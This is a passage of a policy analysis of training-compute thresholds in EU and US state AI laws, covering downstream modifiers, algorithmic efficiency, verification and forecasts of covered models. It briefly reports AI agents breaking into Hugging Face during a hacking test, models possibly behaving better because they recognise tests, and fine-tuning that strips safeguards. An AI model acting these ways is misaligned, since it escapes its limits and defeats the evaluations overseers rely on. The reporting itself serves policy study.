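*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) looks at this question for the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another actor's foundation model by fine-tuning it or adding software around it.

The main argument for placing duties directly on modifiers is that they can undo the original developer's safety work. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions. Another study found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. If the law covers only the original developer, a regulator may have no power to act against the company that made the dangerous change. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids it to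 do itself.

With direct duties, well-meaning companies would also know what the law requires of them. Even a simple registration requirement would give regulators a better idea of who modifies models and how.

The main argument against applying the rules to those who modify existing models is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs burden small companies more, and some would ignore the rules because they wouldn't expect anyone to enforce them. Others could not comply well, because a company that works through an API can't inspect the model's weights and may know little about how it was trained.

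Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. That weakens the argument for immediate duties, but it is not strong evidence that modifications are safe, because news reports about misuse rarely establish whether someone had modified the model.

They consider three alternatives to direct duties:

- **Duties on the original developer.** It could test how its model behaves after fine-tuning, leave a margin of safety, check who its customers are and restrict risky modifications. Many of these measures don't work for open-weight models. They could also lead developers to ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely.
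- **Liability for harm.** Courts can already hold people responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This needs no list of forbidden modifications, but injured people may lack the technical information to prove their case, and the law develops slowly.
- **Voluntary guidance.** Governments can issue it without new legislation and test rules before making them compulsory. Small companies may not have the resources to follow it, and malicious users have no reason to.

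Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would add direct duties only if harm from modified models showed that these measures were not enough.

The proposed test would cover a downstream developer only if the original model was already regulated. The developer must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have another reason to think that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of compute. A covered developer would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

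This test fits the problem better than a compute figure alone. The one-third criterion would miss someone who removes a model's safeguards with 10^21 FLOP, but the proposed test would cover them if the original model was regulated. A malicious person wouldn't register, but regulators could act against them for failing to do so.

The test would do less about medium-compute models. In California, it would exclude modifications of an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because SB 53 doesn't regulate the original. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become dangerous after enough improvement. The test might also exclude a distilled student model, since its developer may have trained a new model without modifying the teacher.

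### Who checks the figure?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to estimate it, for instance from the hardware. Suppose an outsider knows that a company used 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and estimates that the run lasted 80 to 120 days with the chips at 30 to 50 percent of their peak. The total could then be from 5.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is between about half the state threshold and about 30 percent above it.

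*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' records could already provide one, but a developer can avoid this by using its own chips or spreading its training across several cloud companies. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would be a more direct check, but could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

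The EU has the strongest powers to obtain the figure. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it. The Commission can also request information from providers, evaluate their models and require them to take a model off the market. These powers also cover general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold, so a provider can't avoid questions by reporting a low total. Companies that build on a model can file a complaint if they think its provider is breaking the rules.

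California asks for much less. SB 53's basic transparency report must include seven facts, but the model's training compute is not one of them. The Attorney General could probably seek the figure in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the developer was in the wrong tier. However, when the state's Department of Technology advises on the act's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

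New York's transparency reports have the same contents as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents of large frontier developers' disclosure statements, and compute is not among them either. The Department of Financial Services may be able to use its rulemaking power to require compute figures.

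In Illinois, the independent auditor will have access to unredacted documents, which could include training records. But a company hires an auditor only once it accepts that it is a large frontier developer, so the audit won't catch a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt.

An employee might reveal that a company has hidden a training run to avoid its duties. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it admits it, so the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect its safety staff if they report this.

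## How do capable models end up below the compute threshold?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said that some of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

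SB 53's duties for frontier models therefore don't apply to most of these models, even though Anthropic is a large company. A smaller company that matched Anthropic's methods could train an equally capable model and have no duties under the state laws.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same claim that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The claim also fits an earlier statement from Anthropic. Willison (2025) reports in a note added to his blog that the company told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost tens of millions of dollars to train. At the middle rate used earlier, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

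Anthropic's disclosure did not give a total for each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular Claude model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. It also did not explain how Anthropic counted compute. If a larger Claude model generated training data for a smaller one, including the larger model's compute in the count could make the smaller model's total much higher. No outsider has checked the figures.

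Anthropic has argued since June for a lower threshold for large developers, and the disclosure supports its case. McCandlish says a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he has no access to their data. That makes the claim look less like an attempt to burden competitors, but Anthropic also has commercial reasons to tell customers and investors that it needs less compute than its rivals.

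Outside estimates can't settle the matter. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain. He now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make his earlier guess at least three times too high for those models.

IT之家 also reports McCandlish's claim that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site during a test of their hacking abilities. Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have had to be reported, because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

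### The same capability takes less compute each year

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability when they find ways to clean their data, adjust the parameters more effectively or use only part of a model for each token. A model that would have taken slightly more than 10^26 operations to train one year can fall below the state threshold the next.

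How far below the threshold a capable model can fall depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability shrinks, and estimates of that rate differ widely. Researchers got the lowest estimate, about threefold a year, by comparing language models of different ages and sizes and working out how much less compute newer ones needed to predict text equally well. This measure leaves out most of what happens after pretraining, so it probably understates the gain in practical abilities.

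Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, has also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls about sixfold a year, with a wide range. The score combines the results of many tests. Test scores are closer to what lawmakers care about than prediction error is, but they also improve when a developer trains specifically for the tests.

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The researcher grouped models by capability score, then fitted a trend to the models in each group that had used the least compute.

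If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = log 10 ÷ log r

The table applies this to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI's capability score | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
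| MIRI researcher, low | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| MIRI researcher, high | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Under every estimate, the compute needed to reach this capability is well below the state threshold after a year. It is still above the EU threshold under the two lower estimates, so the EU would presume that a model with this capability poses systemic risk, but not under the two higher ones.

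The highest figures are the least reliable. The MIRI researcher acknowledges that the results span a very wide range and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. A critic had argued that two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of the result. The researcher dropped one model at a time and found that neither explained it. But in one group of models, even without Grok 3, the trend was a fall of 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold. A method that gives 16-fold under some choices and 3,000-fold for one group can't estimate the rate precisely.

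A 60-fold yearly rate also can't have held for long. If it had lasted three years, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would have needed only 4.6 × 10^20 in late 2026. A single A100 chip could perform that many operations in under three weeks at peak speed, but nobody trains a model better than GPT-4 on one chip in that time. At a threefold yearly rate, the ability would have needed 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the range of published training runs.

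The estimates may be compatible if they measure different things. The MIRI researcher's figure is for catching up after another developer has shown that a capability is possible. Followers can copy the leader's methods, train on its outputs and avoid its failed experiments. The compute needed to reproduce the capability might fall very fast in the first year after a breakthrough and more slowly later. The first year matters most for a threshold because the capability is still close to the frontier.

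### More capability from the same base model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text of every quality, including wrong answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers, often on math or programming problems that software can check automatically. A model that solved a kind of problem one time in ten can learn to solve it nearly every time. It can also learn to check its work and to try another approach when it gets stuck.

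Training a model on its own attempts at problems can take little compute compared with pretraining. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, or 640 billion tokens in all. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so this training takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That compute counts towards the legal total, but if pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model ends up at about 9.5 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25.

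OpenAI's figures show how much capability this stage can add. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before reinforcement learning. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Kaplan compared these losses with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The results are in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

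| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, meaning it predicted text best, but it scored 12 points below o3. A rule that limited pretraining loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

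OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI seems to have gained more from heavy post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. A ranking by training compute would therefore probably place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

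thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. There are doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens over this period and tested on a small set of data. Those problems could distort a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They are less likely to explain the differences between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which came out within about a year of each other.

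Overall progress also sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The timing alone doesn't establish that these methods caused the change, because developers changed many other things in those years.

Reinforcement learning won't keep models below a threshold indefinitely. If the developer in the example used ten times as much reinforcement learning, total training compute would rise to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Training compute understates a model's capability most when reinforcement learning still uses little compute and each additional operation brings a large improvement.

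### Computation that users pay for later

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced AI, while companies were turning to having models reason at the time of use. The compute used for this reasoning doesn't count towards a training threshold.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 10^16, a hundred times as much. At the middle rate used earlier for training, the longer answer would cost a little over one cent. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, but even at five times that price, a thousand such answers would cost $70.

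Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the result. If a model solves a programming problem 10 percent of the time, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). The actual gain would be smaller, because real attempts aren't fully independent and a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Much of hacking can be checked this way, because an attacker can see at once whether an attack on a test system worked.

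Extra attempts help less when nobody can quickly check a thousand versions, as with a persuasive essay or a laboratory procedure. With more inference compute, a model below the threshold can therefore come close to a larger one at software tasks but remain well behind at others.

Being able to spend more compute when running a model also makes testing before release less conclusive. A developer might test its model with a budget of $1 per task and find nothing dangerous, but a user could later spend $1,000 on a single task. The model's training compute would be the same in both cases.

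### Which developers behind the frontier have capable models?

The clearest cases are developers of open-weight models, since many publish enough information for others to estimate their training compute. The totals here cover pretraining only and use the 6PD formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) with the counts that developers have released.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of state threshold |
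|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3.0% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% | 6.8% |

All three come from Chinese companies and were among the strongest open-weight models of their time. GLM-5 is close enough to the EU threshold that heavy post-training could have pushed it past. A later Z.ai model trained with five times as much compute as GLM-5 would still reach only about a third of the state threshold of 10^26.

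Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities in October 2026. It matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the gap in cyber abilities at 4 to 7 months. For general capability, Epoch AI measures a lag of about 4 months.

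These figures show that anyone can download a model nearly as capable as those only a few companies had half a year earlier. The indexes measure test results, so the figures do not show which models are below a compute threshold. They may also understate how far open-weight developers are behind, because developers can train for well-known tests and the comparison leaves out stronger closed models that companies have built but not yet released.

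A short lag between the best closed models and open-weight models can pose a large risk because it leaves little time to prepare defenses. If the best closed model gained the ability to break into well-defended networks in April, an open-weight model might have it by October. Network operators would have had about six months to prepare, and the open-weight model's developer could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

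Better algorithms alone don't easily explain how closely these developers trail the leaders. GLM-5 used about a fifteenth of 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer would need 1.5 years to make up a 15-fold difference in compute. Even if they became 60 times more efficient each year, it would need about eight months. The measured lags are shorter than both. One possible reason is that many leading models also used less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish claims for Claude. Another is that the followers benefit directly from the leaders' work.

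ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this second effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is part of it. Chinese developers can also use efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, buy the same reinforcement learning tasks or specialized data at a lower price, and learn from published or stolen research. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far, if it could not follow so closely.

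Open-weight models are also only the part of the medium-compute group that outsiders can see. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. A company with a closed model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no reason to publish its compute, and the state laws don't require it to register.

### Small and specialized models

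A general-purpose model doesn't need many parameters to be useful. In November 2026, Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on his laptop to interpret another model's weights. If Qwen 3.8 27B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as the Qwen3 models were, its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

Small models aren't necessarily better behaved than large ones. Anthropic gives its models an automated misalignment score, which measures how often a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. IT之家 reports scores that fall as model size increases, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan cautions that the results are hard to interpret because models have become more aware of when someone is testing them, so some of the improvement could come from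 models behaving better because they recognise the test.

Specialized scientific models can fall below the compute threshold because they can be far smaller than chatbots. Some biological models train on DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and learn to predict how a molecule will fold or what a change in a gene will do. Researchers use them to design medicines and enzymes, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of sequence data, would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/5,600 of the state threshold.

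This example would have been below even Executive Order 14110's special threshold for biological models, and none of the four current laws has such a threshold. Lowering the general compute threshold would not bring biological models under SB 53 or the AI Act, because both cover only models that can do a wide range of tasks, so even a protein model trained with 10^27 operations could be outside both.

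Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Training data matters a lot, since a model that has never seen the sequences of dangerous viruses is likely to be less useful for modifying them. Causing harm with a biological model also requires someone who can do the laboratory work. A general-purpose model could lower that barrier by explaining the specialized tool and operating it for the user, but the law would assess the two models separately, if at all.

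### Compute still predicts who leads

McCandlish's claim covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the strongest. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov notes that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading frontier models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a lower threshold, and a high estimate helps his argument. But he and McCandlish could both be right if one or two very large models are the most capable and a number of smaller ones are nearly as capable.

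McCandlish still describes compute as an important basis for AI research. One reason is that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A company with many chips can try more ideas, even if the model it releases comes from a fairly small training run. A threshold that counts only the final run would miss this advantage.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in pretraining the best guide to how AI is advancing. He says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical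 problems.

This supports the case for large pretraining runs, but better algorithms also reduce loss, and OpenAI has not separated their effect from that of additional compute. thezvi points out that lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

For lawmakers, the most important question is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. backslashN worries that agreements to monitor large computing clusters would fail if frontier models can be trained on clusters too small to attract attention. Nesov thinks there may still be some margin before that happens. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developers have since found make training about three times as efficient. On those numbers, another developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it today, and more to match its successors.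 By the efficiency estimates above, that margin would disappear within a few months to two years, depending on how far below 10^26 FLOP monitoring could still detect a training run.

A developer can lead on compute without leaving the others far behind in capability because, according to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If a step takes four times as much, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute is one step behind, and a developer with a tenth is about 1.7 steps behind. Compute would then predict their order correctly, but the developer with a tenth would still reach every level at least 1.7 steps below the leader's, including any at which models become dangerous.

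## How many developers will the thresholds catch as training runs grow?

Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push some models over a fixed threshold, while better methods let other capable models stay below it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth continued at that rate for three more years, the largest run would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, over 600 times the state threshold and over 6,000 times the EU threshold.

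A developer could then be far behind the leaders and still exceed both thresholds. It would not need to be especially rich either. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, as Epoch AI expects, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $139 million today would cost about $37 million in five years. Orrick calls this "scope creep", because a law written for a few well-resourced companies would come to cover many others.

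### Two forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts with 90 percent confidence that 103 to 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It builds scenarios for how each year's new models will be spread across levels of training compute, then counts those above each threshold. In the forecast, each year adds more models above the thresholds than the year before.

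Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run of each year:

largest run = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold and the length of the run 1.13-fold. Together, these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 that Epoch AI uses. The projection then assumes that the year's other models are spread below the largest run in roughly the same pattern as in 2010–2024, and counts how many are above each threshold.

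Three inputs differ between its scenarios. "Near the largest run" means using more than a tenth of that run's compute. The last two columns are running totals.

| Scenario | Cost of largest chip cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
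| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because training alone would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, as much as the highest estimate Epoch AI found for all AI use. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely, even after halving the investment it first assumed.

The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Interpolating between these suggests 140 to 160 at the end of 2028, around the top of the other forecast's range. But both forecasts rely mainly on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

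### The count so far

Epoch AI's median projection was that 10 models would be above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but far fewer are known. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025, and only two had estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative and gives a range that starts at 5 × 10^25.

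Grok 4 came out soon afterwards. A year later, in July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful", without naming them. The same article forecasts about 30 by 2027, which would be a steep rise in six months.

The conservative scenario, with about 10 models by the start of 2027, therefore looks closest so far. The true number could be higher, because developers rarely publish their compute. But McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP also points to a low count, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that could easily have trained many models above that level.

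Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that the start has been slow because the leading companies have put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. They want to be sure a method works before they pay for a very large run. Grok 4 shows the risk of scaling up early, since reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

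If that explanation is right, companies have postponed some large runs and will do them later. The slow start is also weak evidence about the 2030 count. Epoch AI's early projections depend heavily on how many companies train models with nearly as much compute as the largest run. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be about average, so the count would depend mostly on how many notable models developers release in total.

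The count above 10^25 FLOP is also uncertain because Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't rule out. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would also overstate the compute of a developer with unusually efficient training.

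### More models than developers

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves to future work. Its list of 33 models gives a rough idea of that number. Judging by their names, the models come from 12 developers: eight from OpenAI, six from Google, five from Anthropic, two each from Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai, and one each from Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia.

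That is 2.75 models per developer. At the same ratio, 30 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 11 developers, and 235 would mean about 85. The ratio could easily change. It rises as established developers release new models every year, and falls as cheaper training brings in newcomers with a single model.

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is the clearest case of a developer far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Aramco's Metabrain model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If Aramco offered the model in the EU, the law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, as it does for OpenAI's largest models. Five other models on the list are within 20 percent of the threshold, so a small error in the estimates could take them off the list.

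Scope creep burdens newcomers much less under the state laws than in the EU. A company that trains its first model above 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million a year enters only the lower tier, which has light duties. In the EU, a company of any size that passes 10^25 FLOP takes on the full systemic-risk duties, unless it successfully contests the presumption. The EU threshold is also ten times lower, so it is likely to catch far more companies.

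The number of models also matters to regulators, and the forecasts probably understate it. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 once. But under SB 53, a substantially modified version of a frontier model needs its own transparency report.

Epoch AI's projections also leave out many models well behind the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. That is nearly a fourfold undercount at a threshold less than a thousandth of the largest run's compute. If the largest runs keep growing, 10^25 FLOP will be equally far behind them within a few years.

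### Do the extra models belong in the tier?

Whether the tier should cover more developers over time depends on its purpose. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025, because training methods will have improved. If the 2025 model was capable enough to need a risk assessment, the 2029 model probably will be too, so there is good reason for a law meant to prevent catastrophic harm to cover both.

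The argument for leaving out the 2029 model is that its abilities would no longer be new. By then, researchers would have studied many models with similar abilities, and companies and governments would have had time to prepare defences. Another model would add little risk if people could already download several like it. This argument is reasonable for abilities that defenders can prepare for, such as finding software flaws that companies can then fix. It is weaker for help with biological weapons, because defences take much longer to build and each additional source of help could matter.

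Regulators also have limited staff. An office that can properly examine 15 models a year might learn more from doing so than from reading 150 brief reports, especially if most of the reports came from companies that had copied well-understood methods. But it could examine the most capable models first and still require basic reports on the rest.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Lawmakers could instead define the top tier relative to the largest training run so far, for instance as all models trained with at least a tenth of its compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's projections also suggest a fairly stable but lower number. Its median scenario has 11 models near the largest run in 2030, and the historical median is three a year.

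The regulator's workload would be predictable, and a company like Aramco would leave the tier as the leaders moved ahead. The drawback is that a model could also leave the tier without becoming any safer. How long it stayed would depend on the growth of the largest run:

t = log(10 ÷ k) ÷ log g

Here t is the number of years a model stays in the tier, g is the factor by which the largest run grows each year, and k is the largest run's compute divided by the model's compute when the model is released. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the model with the largest run would stay in the tier for about 17 months. A model with half as much compute would stay for a year, and one with a fifth as much for about five months.

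Suppose a developer releases the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the largest run is 5 × 10^26. The threshold is 5 × 10^25, so the model is in the top tier. A year later, the largest run is 2.5 × 10^27 and the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26. People are still using the same weights, perhaps with better software around them, but the model is now below the threshold and the developer no longer has to assess its risks.

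A law could prevent this by keeping a model in its tier once it has entered. But the law would still treat equally capable models differently, because a similar model that another developer trained a year later would never enter the tier.

A relative threshold also requires someone to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. If Grok 4 is the largest, a tenth of its compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Sacks is right that the leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a tenth is 10^26, the same as the current state threshold. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would be in the tier only in the first case, and its developer would have no way to find out which case applied. A regulator could solve part of this problem by collecting compute figures in confidence and announcing a fixed number each January.

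The larger problem is that a relative threshold doesn't account for gains in efficiency. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are already below 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold that rose fivefold a year would soon exempt much more capable ones. It would keep the number of covered models steady but provide less safety than a fixed threshold.

### Who can change the numbers?

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it writes itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

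Those two reasons can conflict, because better algorithms support lowering the threshold while cheaper computation supports raising it. The Commission had not changed the figure by July 2026.

California's process is slower. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. But because legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions, the Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations. Any change would require the legislature to pass a bill and the governor to sign it.

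An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. By then, at recent growth rates, the largest training run would be about five times larger than when the department made its recommendation. Changing California's threshold would also leave those in New York and Illinois unchanged, because each state has its own statute.

The California Department of Technology has to advise on all three definitions. Under the statute, "frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced frontier developers. Read literally, this favours raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, even if models below it are becoming more dangerous. But it doesn't clearly rule out lowering the threshold, because some models at the frontier of capability now take less than 10^26 FLOP to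 train.

The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can check. A threshold tied to a secret training run would do badly on all three criteria. A fixed number that the state reviews every year fits them better.

Federal rules could also affect the result, because the department has to follow a definition in federal law or regulation as far as it suits SB 53's purposes. According to Mondaq, a recent executive order from President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure.

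The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026. The department accepted public comments only until the end of May, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its models had used. The department can still consider that disclosure because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but other companies and researchers could not address the disclosure in their comments.

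California published recommendations on AI safety law in November 2026, in a report that the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report came from an executive order and a panel of outside experts, and is separate from the department's yearly review of the definitions.

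## What changes to the tiers are being proposed?

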